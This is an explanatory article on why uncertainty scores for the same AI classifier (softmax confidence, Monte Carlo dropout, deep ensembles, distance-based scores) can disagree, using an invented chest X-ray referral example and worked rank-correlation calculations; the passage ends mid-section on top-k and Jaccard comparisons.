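# When uncertainty measures for the same AI model disagree, and what that means for relying on it in critical applications

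## What an uncertainty score is for

An uncertainty score is a number attached to a single output of an AI model, and a higher score is supposed to mean that the output is less reliable. The score is meant to help a user, such as a doctor, judge whether a particular answer is wrong. The model's accuracy can't be used for this because it is an average over many cases. Most research on uncertainty scores concerns classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each input (a photograph, a scan, a stretch of DNA) to one of a fixed set of classes, but the same problem arises with language models.

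An uncertainty score can be computed in several ways. The method that takes the least compute subtracts softmax confidence, the highest class probability from the network's last layer, from one. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures the spread of the outputs. A deep ensemble measures the spread across several networks trained separately on the same task. A distance-based score measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, reviewed 30 medical studies and found that Monte Carlo dropout was the most common choice and that the field had no consensus on the best method. The choice matters because these scores often rank the same inputs differently.

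An invented hospital will serve as the example from here on. It uses a network to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The training images all came from adults and from the hospital's own two machines. In a typical week the network labels 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 of them wrong. Each answer comes with an uncertainty score. If the score is above a fixed number, the referral threshold, the X-ray goes to a radiologist, who reads it from scratch; otherwise the network's answer goes straight into the patient's record. Referral means handing over a case in this way, to a human or to some fallback system. (Papers also speak of "selective prediction", "abstention" or a "reject option".)

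Suppose the threshold sends 200 X-rays a week to the radiologist. If the score is uninformative, those 200 are a random fifth of the total and include about 10 of the 50 errors. With a good score, they might include 40. The other 10 errors would still go into the record without a human looking at them, and any safety argument has to account for them.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used past mammograms from the German screening programme to simulate a system in which a network decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. When the network decided every case itself, it did worse than a single radiologist. At two sites that had supplied no training data, it found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with the radiologist's 87.2%, and raised more false alarms. With referral, the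 network and radiologist together found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and cleared slightly more of the healthy women. The referral rule therefore made the network useful even though it was less accurate than the radiologist. Vara, the company behind the system, paid for the work. The data contain only cancers that screening had detected, so a cancer that both human readers missed could not be counted as an error.

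### Catching errors and spotting unfamiliar inputs

The hospital needs a score that ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. It also needs a way to identify X-rays unlike those in the training data, and both must keep working when machines or patients change. A score can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another.

The usual measure of the ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The hospital's 50 errors and 950 correct answers make 47,500 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 38,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the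 term "proxy failure" for a score that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones because it carries little information about correctness.

The same abbreviation is also used for other rankings, which can mislead readers. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) report 0.94 for their network in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. This is the probability that the network assigns a higher malignancy probability to a malignant nodule than to a benign one. It measures the classifier, not the quality of its uncertainty score.

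Even a high AUROC on errors doesn't show how often a model is wrong. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two "evidential" methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, separated wrong answers from right ones considerably better than the rest, but they also made more mistakes. Their advantage disappeared when every method withheld its most uncertain answers and accuracy was measured on the remainder.

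Unfamiliar inputs raise a different difficulty. Softmax probabilities must sum to one over the available classes, so a network can give a high score to one of them even when the input belongs to none. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) uses a cactus, and supposes that the network returns 0.15 for one class and 0.85 for the other. But the same review cites evidence that softmax confidence flags unfamiliar images reasonably well when the network is deep and the data are not very ambiguous.

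In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive a different ideal score for each job. For deciding which answers to withhold, the ideal score is the expected loss on that input, which at the hospital is the chance that the label is wrong. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is p_ood(x)/p_id(x), a ratio that does not involve the correct label. It divides how common an input like x is in the outside data by how common it is in the model's training data.

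A network trained without any images of children may well be right about a child whose image shows one lung almost entirely white. The same network does little better than chance on an adult's image with a faint, ambiguous smudge, even though that kind of image is ordinary. An ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs would refer the child's image and leave the adult's to the network, while an ideal detector of errors would do the opposite.

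Something close to this happened in the ImageNet comparison. The distance-based Mahalanobis score was the best at telling clean photographs from artificially corrupted ones, but could not separate right answers from wrong ones among the clean photographs. Its win calls for some caution, because it was the only method fitted to that particular strength of corruption, its lead vanished at the next strength up, and a closely related method came last. Its rank correlation with a plain network's score, which measures how similarly the two scores order the same cases, was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this promising, since two scores that overlap so little might together cover two jobs.

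### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. At the hospital, a third X-ray machine, a new children's ward or a bad flu season could cause it. Some shifts make individual images look unusual, while others only change how often familiar kinds of images appear.

Sadib and colleagues provide the closest real counterpart to the invented hospital. They trained five networks on thyroid ultrasound images and referred an image to a radiologist when the five disagreed too much, or when their average probability of malignancy fell in a middle range. They set the disagreement threshold so that about 80% of images would pass that first gate. On held-out images from the same collection, 31.14% ended up with the radiologist. On 614 images from another collection, with the policy frozen, 63.0% did. (The 83.7% in the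 paper's abstract comes from a stricter policy, so it should not be set against the 31.14%.)

The doubling of referrals is partly what one would hope for, since the networks disagreed more on images unlike their training data. But the answers the system still gave were less reliable. On the original collection, 95.10% of the nodules it recommended for biopsy were malignant, compared with 62.4% on the outside collection. Part of that drop comes from the outside collection's smaller share of malignant nodules, 38% against 71%, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this difference alone would have lowered the number only to about 83%.

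An uncertainty score can even do worse than random referral. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested scores on microscope images of tissue under a realistic distribution shift, rejecting the most uncertain cases first and measuring accuracy on the rest. With one method, accuracy fell as more cases were rejected, whereas random rejection would have left it flat. The model was therefore right more often on the rejected cases than on those that remained.

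When Mucsányi and colleagues increasingly corrupted ImageNet photographs, accuracy dropped below 25%, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones hardly changed for any method except Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of small images, the scores deteriorated along with the accuracy. They suspect the difference comes from the variety of ImageNet's training images. A hospital's archive is probably closer to CIFAR-10 in variety, if not in resolution, so it would be unwise to count on the ImageNet result there.

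Shift also worsens calibration, which is a separate property from ranking. A model is calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, only 19 of which reported calibration. Among those 19, the median gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.08 on internal tests and 0.17 under shift.

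### Two reasons to be unsure

Much of this literature divides uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input itself, so collecting more data doesn't reduce it. If the X-ray of the adult with the faint smudge doesn't contain the answer, more X-rays won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. In the child's case, a few thousand labelled X-rays of children would probably be enough. The distinction came into machine learning from risk analysis and reliability engineering.

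The reason a model is uncertain affects whether referral to a radiologist helps. A radiologist who has read many children's X-rays can settle the child's case at a glance, but may be no better than the network at reading the smudge, so that patient needs a different test.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the system's design. Fakour and colleagues show how adding a second input feature can separate classes that overlapped, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but also spread the training data more thinly, which raises epistemic uncertainty. At the hospital, adding a blood test to the X-ray could have that effect. Loftus and colleagues, by contrast, list extra inputs of this kind as a way to reduce epistemic uncertainty. A vendor's claim that a score "measures epistemic uncertainty" is therefore hard to check unless the vendor specifies the model and its inputs.

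### Scores have no answer key

Researchers can't check an uncertainty score against a biopsy or a later diagnosis, as they can a classifier's label. If the network gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia and she turns out to have it, the 30% may still have been right. Researchers therefore judge scores by proxies, which have their own problems.

Errors are the most direct proxy for uncertainty, but they are informative only over many cases. Another proxy is human disagreement. If ten radiologists split evenly over an X-ray, a good score should presumably be high. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) found that a model was more uncertain on the cases that divided pathologists. Results on everyday images are less encouraging. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations between 0.24 and 0.55 for the uncertainty of single models, and *Uncertainty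 Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) found weak correlations or none for several methods. How much this matters depends on what the score is for, because human disagreement stands in for aleatoric uncertainty. Doctors can agree completely about a child's X-ray that is unlike the network's training data, and they can also all be wrong.

Paplhám and colleagues estimated regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfectly informed predictor would avoid. Regret can't be computed on ordinary data sets, which have one label per image, so they used data sets with many human labels per image (about fifty in one of them) and treated the spread of those labels as the true distribution. They then ranked fourteen methods by regret and by the usual proxies. On the data set with about fifty labels per image, the ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the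 ranking by detection of mildly unfamiliar images, and 0.04 for very unfamiliar ones. Its correlation with the ranking by error detection was 0.96, though the agreement was weaker on some data sets where most of the remaining error was aleatoric. They conclude that anyone proposing a score for epistemic uncertainty must state the decision it is meant to support. *probly* (2026), a software library for these methods, also evaluates each score against a stated use.

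### Three meanings of "the same model"

Papers that report disagreement between scores "for the same model" do not all make the same comparison, and what a disagreement can mean depends on the comparison.

In a one-network comparison, every score comes from a single set of weights. The hospital could compute softmax confidence and a distance-based score from the network it runs, and any disagreement would come from the scores themselves. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) appears to do this for language models by holding the model fixed and comparing how different scores rank the same responses.

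An extra-copies comparison sets a score from one network against a score that needs further trained networks, typically a deep ensemble. Training involves random starting weights and a random order of examples, and Gawlikowski and colleagues point out that two runs can give quite different predictions for a single input. The ensemble also produces its own averaged answer, so the two scores may be judged against different sets of errors. If a hospital validates an ensemble and then installs only one of its members, it hasn't tested the product it is using. The problem remains even when the networks share an architecture. Mucsányi and colleagues, for example, started from the same kind of pretrained network each time but gave each method its own further training.

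A one-ensemble comparison computes several statistics from the same group of networks. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) does this with many statistics and one set of sampled models. Such statistics can still disagree sharply. If five networks all give an X-ray a 55% chance of pneumonia, the spread between them is zero, while softmax confidence is near its minimum.

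Sadib and colleagues compared an ensemble of five networks with its individual members, and compared two uncertainty statistics within the ensemble. They measured the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over every possible share of answers to keep, so lower is better. With softmax confidence, the ensemble scored 0.0310 and its members averaged 0.0324 on their own. Switching the ensemble to mutual information, which measures how far the five networks disagree, raised its figure to 0.0450. The choice of statistic therefore mattered about ten times as much as the choice between one network and five. They still kept mutual information as their main statistic because they had set out to study disagreement between networks, and because no statistic came out best on every clinical outcome.

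Anyone reporting a disagreement should therefore label it "one network", "extra copies" or "one ensemble". Without the label, a reader cannot tell whether the disagreement is between two formulas, between two training runs, or between scores for different answers.

Suppose a woman with a metal rod in her spine has an X-ray at the invented hospital. The network classifies the image as "no pneumonia" with a softmax confidence of 0.97, well within the range where images skip the radiologist's review. The distance-based score ranks the same image among the most unusual of the month. Which score should the hospital rely on, and how does their disagreement affect its claim that the system can detect its own possible errors?

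## How the main scores are computed and why they can differ

The two scores for the woman with the metal rod come from different parts of the same network. A classifier first turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns these into class probabilities. Softmax confidence uses only the probabilities, and a distance-based score uses only the features. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles vary the network itself. Each method therefore leaves out some information, which determines the errors it can miss.

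### Softmax confidence and entropy

The last layer gives each class c a raw score z_c, known as a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The uncertainty score is one minus the largest p_c. Suppose the woman's X-ray gets a logit of 3.5 for "no pneumonia" and 0 for "pneumonia". Softmax confidence is then exp(3.5) / (exp(3.5) + exp(0)), or 0.97. Logits of 103.5 and 100 would give the same 0.97, because softmax depends only on the gap between them.

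Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this score to find both errors and unfamiliar inputs. They also reported the average confidence on wrong answers to show that the score is misleading on its own, but ranking answers by confidence can still be useful. If a network's confidence were typically 0.90 on its errors and 0.99 on its correct answers, 0.90 would be much too high as a probability of being correct, but a threshold between the two would catch many of the errors.

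Entropy is an alternative that uses all the class probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same amount. For two classes, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. With two classes, as at the hospital, entropy and softmax confidence always rank cases in the same order, but with three or more they may not. For example, softmax confidence ranks probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) as more uncertain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) because the highest probability is lower. Entropy ranks the second set as more uncertain, at 0.95 compared with 0.69.

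Both scores require almost no extra computation, since the network already computes the probabilities, and they work with any classifier that has a softmax layer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared several methods as triggers for a fallback system and rated this approach as requiring minimal effort in both training and use.

### Monte Carlo dropout

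Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step the software sets a random subset of the network's units to zero, which helps to prevent overfitting. Developers normally turn this off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Run the same input through the network T times, with a new random subset of units switched off each time.
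2. Average the T sets of probabilities to get the prediction.
3. Measure how much the T sets differ, or take the entropy of their average.

Their justification is that this approximates Bayesian inference, in which a model has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting.

In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits classified twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The predicted label changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For images in the middle of the series, the probability of the predicted class varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 over 100 runs, so a single run could have returned a 5 with high confidence.

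If the network already uses dropout, it doesn't need retraining, but every input needs T runs. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 were enough for most statistics. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, estimated that prediction time typically increases a hundredfold. The runs can happen in parallel only if the hardware has enough capacity.

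Weiss and Tonella tried dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that switching off more units did not make the spread more informative. Low rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well, and very high rates made the scores worse.

### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) use several complete networks instead of random runs of one network. They train M networks on the same task, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples, and average their probabilities. They recommend five networks as a default.

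An older technique, bagging, trains each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In experiments with deep ensembles, bagging made the results worse, so every network was given the full training set. The members of a deep ensemble therefore differ only because of randomness in training. If the hospital's archive has no images of children, none of its five networks has seen one.

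Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the resources of one, but the answers themselves tend to improve. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the gain came from the first five.

They point out that dropout can itself be seen as an ensemble whose members share their weights, which is one reason the two methods can disagree. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, cite work suggesting that dropout and similar methods tend to explore variations on a single trained solution, while separately trained networks often arrive at different solutions. If the hospital's network relies on a misleading shadow, most of its dropout versions probably do too, but a network trained from scratch might not.

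Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared dropout with an ensemble by training both on handwritten digits and testing them on images of letters, so every answer was wrong. Dropout was highly confident about some of the letters. The ensemble's entropy on letters rose much faster than dropout's as they added members. But the ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Separately trained members can still make the same mistake if the training data lead them all to it.

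### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Running a model M times with dropout, or running an ensemble of M models once, produces M sets of probabilities for one input, p_1 to p_M. The predictive entropy is H(p̄), the entropy of their average p̄. It can be high because each set spreads its probability over several answers, or because different sets put most of their probability on different answers. A short calculation separates these two causes.

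Since p̄ is an average over members, the predictive entropy is

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) ln p̄(c)

Now replace ln p̄(c) with ln p_m(c) − ln [p_m(c) / p̄(c)], which is the same quantity. The sum then falls into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c p_m(c) ln [p_m(c) / p̄(c)], which is zero when a member's probabilities match the average and positive otherwise. The left-hand part is the members' average entropy, and the right-hand part is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define an ensemble's disagreement as the sum of these divergences without dividing by M, so for an ensemble of fixed size, their measure and mutual information rank inputs in the same order.

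Average member entropy is high when each network spreads its probability over several classes. Researchers usually interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty, because networks trained on plenty of data should all learn that such an input could belong to more than one class. Mutual information is high when the members' predictions disagree. Researchers usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, because enough data on similar inputs should make the members agree. How well each score tracks its kind of uncertainty in trained networks is an empirical question.

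*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) notes that a network may give two classes equal probability because the input is ambiguous, or because the input is unlike its training data and the network is extrapolating. If every ensemble member extrapolates to the same even split, mutual information is zero and the calculation labels all the uncertainty "aleatoric", although more data might remove it. For a single network run once, mutual information is always zero, so its entropy can't be split in this way.

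Other statistics summarise the same M sets of probabilities. Class variance measures how much the members' probabilities for each class vary, averaged over the classes. The variation ratio is the share of members whose top class differs from the ensemble's answer. Weiss and Tonella ranked fifteen combinations of network type and statistic on three image tasks, using a score that rises with both accuracy on the accepted cases and the share of cases accepted. With the same ensembles of up to fifty networks, the variation ratio had an average rank of 2.8, while mutual information had one of 7.6. Some of that lead may arise because the variation ratio can take only a limited number of values, so a threshold often can't hit its target exactly. In several tests, the variation ratio let more cases through than the other statistics did.

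### Distance-based scores

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score for deep classifiers. To set it up, the hospital would run all its training images through the network and record the features f(x) from the layer before the last. It would then compute the average features μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix S, which describes how much the features vary around those averages and which of them vary together. The uncertainty score of a new image is its distance from the nearest class:

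D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 units from the class average on the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to an image's score. The same deviation on the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16, because training images hardly ever deviate that far on that feature.

After the setup, the hospital needs to store only the matrix and one average per class, and each new image requires one run of the network plus a small calculation. The published method, however, has two refinements. It changes the image very slightly before measuring its distance, to bring it closer to the nearest class. It also combines distances from several layers, using weights learned on validation samples.

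These refinements make a large difference. In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect photographs of house numbers, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Softmax confidence detected 32.5% of the house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis score 54.5%, and the Mahalanobis score with both refinements 96.4%. Two teams that report "the Mahalanobis distance" may therefore have computed quite different scores.

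The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to their network's features and found that they did not fit this shape. Their alternative does not assume any shape. It rescales each image's list of features to length one, then scores a new image by its ordinary distance to the k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

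They set the threshold at the distance that lets a high share of familiar images through, typically 95%, so they need no examples of unfamiliar ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still uses this score, with a threshold based on the distances between the reference images. The drawback is that the hospital must store the features of its whole training set. Search software can find neighbours in milliseconds, even in very large collections. For a related score, Mandelbaum and Weinshall cut the stored set to 5% of its size without losing performance.

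These two distances can give very different results even on the same network. Sun and colleagues report how many unfamiliar images pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. For images of house numbers, 9.2% passed with Mahalanobis distance and 28.0% with nearest neighbours. For photographs of places, 83.5% passed with Mahalanobis and 47.8% with nearest neighbours. If the hospital had tested only one kind of unfamiliar image, it could easily have picked the worse score for the other kind.

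One reason the scores can differ is that rescaling the features to length one discards their overall size. If an image's features are all exactly three times those of a training image, the two images' features will be identical after rescaling, but the new image's Mahalanobis distance may be very large.

Some neighbour-based scores measure whether nearby training labels agree with the prediction, not how far away the neighbours are. Mandelbaum and Weinshall compute the share of the k nearest training images that belong to the predicted class, giving closer images more weight. If the model predicts "no pneumonia" for an X-ray and all k neighbours have that label, the score indicates full confidence however far away they are. Papernot and McDaniel count the neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction, at every layer of the network. Both scores may therefore flag an ambiguous image, whose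 neighbours have mixed labels, but miss one that is far from the training data. A product description that mentions only "nearest-neighbour uncertainty" doesn't specify whether the score measures distance or label agreement.

### Three inputs that separate the scores

Suppose the hospital now runs an ensemble of two networks, and three X-rays arrive.

X-ray A has a faint smudge. Similar smudges are common in the archive, and about half of the images with them turned out to show pneumonia. Both networks give "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" a probability of 0.5 each.

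X-ray B also has features close to those of the training images, but it combines two signs that don't normally occur together. One network has learned to rely mainly on the first sign and returns (0.99, 0.01), while the other relies on the second and returns (0.01, 0.99).

X-ray C shows a metal implant and is far from all the training data. Both networks return (0.99, 0.01).

| X-ray | One minus softmax confidence, either network alone | Predictive entropy of the ensemble | Mutual information | Distance to training data |
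|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | small |
| B | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.637 | small |
| C | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0 | large |

For X-ray B, the average of the two predictions is (0.5, 0.5), so the predictive entropy is 0.693, the same as for A. Each network's own entropy is −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.056. Subtracting this from 0.693 gives a mutual information of 0.637. For A, each network's own entropy is 0.693, so the mutual information is 0.

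If the radiologist had time for only one of the three cases, softmax confidence from a single network would point to A, mutual information to B and the distance score to C. The ensemble's predictive entropy would tie A and B and rank C last. No two of the four scores give the same order, even though all four are computed correctly.

If the hospital ran only one of the two networks, B would look like an easy case, with 99% confidence, and the distance score wouldn't flag it either. Monte Carlo dropout would flag B if switching off some units made the network rely on the other sign. But if the network had learned only one of the two signs, every run could return much the same confident answer.

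### Confidence far from the training data

Two networks can both assign 99% confidence to their predictions for an X-ray that resembles nothing they were trained on. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of softmax. Softmax confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes, and an input can be far from both that boundary and all the training data.

In many networks the problem gets worse with distance. Their units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If one input feature keeps increasing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits change linearly, and the gap between the top two normally keeps growing.

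If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 with every step, it is 2 after 4 steps, and softmax confidence is 0.88. Confidence reaches 0.98 after 8 steps and 0.99995 after 20. It rises only because the input has become more extreme, without any new evidence.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU networks become fully confident in one class when all features of an input grow together. Ulmer and Cinà proved the same for a single growing feature, provided that in the outermost region every logit depends on that feature and no two logits depend on it to the same degree. If two did, the gap between them could stay constant.

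Only part of this result carries over to ensembles and dropout. For these methods, Ulmer and Cinà prove that softmax confidence, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information each approach a fixed value as the feature grows, but they don't prove that this value corresponds to low uncertainty.

An ensemble's mutual information depends on how its members extrapolate. If the conditions for full confidence hold for every member, each ends up giving all its probability to a single class. The ensemble's average is then the share of votes each class receives. Each member's own entropy falls to zero, so mutual information equals the entropy of the vote. With five networks and two classes, a unanimous vote gives a mutual information of 0, a vote of 4 to 1 gives 0.50, and a vote of 3 to 2 gives 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. So an ensemble can flag a very strange input strongly or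 not at all. Unanimity is probably a good deal more common than the one time in sixteen expected from five coin tosses, because networks trained on the same images do not vote independently.

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks to predict carbon dioxide levels in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and tested them beyond the training period. The predictions were poor, but with ReLU units the spread between dropout runs grew with distance from the data, as it should. (With tanh units, which level off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded.) These networks predicted a quantity, whereas a classifier passes its logits through softmax, which can hide the spread. Disagreement remains visible when runs favour different classes. But when all the runs favour the same class, softmax turns their large logit gaps into probabilities near 1, so the growing spread no longer shows in the output.

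The theory explains how overconfidence arises but can't predict the score of any particular X-ray, because it describes what happens as a feature grows without limit, and pixels have a maximum brightness. A metal rod also changes a whole patch of the image, not one feature. Ulmer and Cinà experimented on artificial data with two features and found large regions of constant confidence stretching away from the training points. They also found exceptions near the boundaries between classes, and the constant regions were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. They conclude that such scores can sometimes detect unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably.

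The Mahalanobis score keeps growing as the features move away from the class averages, so it doesn't level off in this way. But it depends only on what the features contain. If the network has filtered out everything irrelevant to pneumonia by the second-to-last layer, the rod may barely affect the score. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than the final features did, so they combined several layers.

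### Ambiguity close to the training data

Distance scores have the opposite weakness. They don't measure how evenly an image is balanced between the classes, so an ambiguous image can get an ordinary score.

A calculation under the assumptions of Lee and colleagues shows how little ambiguity between classes may affect the Mahalanobis score. Suppose the network has 512 features, as Sun and colleagues' did on CIFAR-10, and the features of two classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape whose averages lie 4 standard deviations apart. Images drawn from either cloud then have an average score of 512, one unit for each feature, with a standard deviation of 32.

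An image exactly halfway between the classes is 2 standard deviations from each average in the direction that separates them, which adds 2² = 4 to its score. The other 511 directions add about 511, as they would for any image. The total is about 515, practically the same as the 512 of an ordinary image. Softmax confidence would distinguish this image from one at the centre of either cloud. If the two classes are equally common, the correct probability of pneumonia for the halfway image is 0.5, while the correct confidence for an image at either centre is 0.9997.

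This may partly explain why the Mahalanobis score did so badly at finding errors among clean photographs in the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues. Errors on familiar kinds of images tend to lie near the boundary between classes, and when that boundary runs through a region with many training examples, being close to it barely affects the distance.

The same holds for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. X-ray A's smudge has many close neighbours in the archive, about half of them from patients with pneumonia. If the hospital adds another thousand X-rays with similar smudges, the k-th nearest neighbour will be closer and the uncertainty score will fall, even though the smudge is as ambiguous as before.

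## How to measure agreement between scores

To measure how far its softmax and distance-based scores agree, the hospital would first fix one set of test X-rays that played no part in training the network or tuning either score, then compute every score on the same outputs. If the scores come from different networks, these should be the outputs the hospital will use. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) compared methods that needed separately trained networks. They kept the test set fixed and trained the networks to similar accuracy, so that a difference between scores would not simply reflect a weaker model.

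Each score should also be computed the way it would be in practice. For their rank comparisons, Saran and colleagues used the spread in the probability of the true class, which works in a study with labelled data. The hospital doesn't know the true class of a new X-ray, so it would have to use the predicted class.

Next, higher values must mean more uncertainty for every score. If someone forgets to subtract softmax confidence from one, its correlation with the other scores changes sign, and the list of "most uncertain" cases contains the most confident ones.

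The hospital can then compare the full rankings, the cases at the top of each ranking and the resulting referral decisions, and give an interval for each figure. Ten invented X-rays show how much the results can differ. One network produced all the scores, and rank 1 is the most uncertain X-ray. X-ray 7 belongs to the woman with the metal rod.

| X-ray | One minus softmax confidence | Rank | Distance to training data | Rank |
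|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 515 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2 | 550 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 3 | 500 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 4 | 505 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 5 | 535 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 6 | 525 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 7 | 900 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 8 | 470 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 9 | 485 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 10 | 480 | 9 |

### Comparing the full rankings

Pearson correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line. For scores a and b with averages ā and b̄, it is

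r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

For the ten X-rays, r is −0.20, which suggests a slight tendency to disagree, but that value depends almost entirely on the woman's distance of 900. If her distance were 560, she would still rank first and no other rank would change, but r would be +0.35. The size of the gaps between scores usually doesn't matter to the hospital, because a referral rule depends only on which cases lie above a threshold.

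Spearman's rho avoids this problem by computing the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a case's two ranks and n is the number of cases. The squared differences in the table add up to 86, so ρ = 1 − 516/990 = 0.48.

Kendall's tau compares pairs of cases. A pair is concordant if both scores put the same case first, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

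τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The ten X-rays make 45 pairs, of which 29 are concordant and 16 discordant, so τ is 0.29. The probability that the two scores put a randomly chosen pair in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, here 64%. Tau is usually smaller than rho on the same data. For scores that follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, a rho of 0.50 corresponds to a tau of about 0.35, so a tau from one study isn't directly comparable with a rho from another.

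The moderate rho of 0.48 comes entirely from X-rays 8, 9 and 10, which are safe by both scores. Of the 29 concordant pairs, 21 consist of one of these three and one of the other seven. Among those seven, rho is −0.43. The hospital would be unlikely to refer the three easy cases under either score, so the agreement they add has little bearing on which X-rays it refers.

### Comparing the most uncertain cases

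Top-k overlap counts how many cases are among the k most uncertain on both scores. The three most uncertain X-rays in the table are 1, 2 and 3 by the softmax score and 7, 2 and 5 by the distance score. Only X-ray 2 is on both lists. Two random lists of three from ten cases would share 0.9 cases on average, so the overlap is about what chance would give, despite the moderate rank correlation.

Saran and colleagues count how many of the 100 most uncertain cases two methods share. This count means little without the size of the test set, because two random lists of 100 would share 50 cases on average if the test set had 200 cases, but only one if it had 10,000.

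Jaccard similarity divides the number of cases on both lists by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

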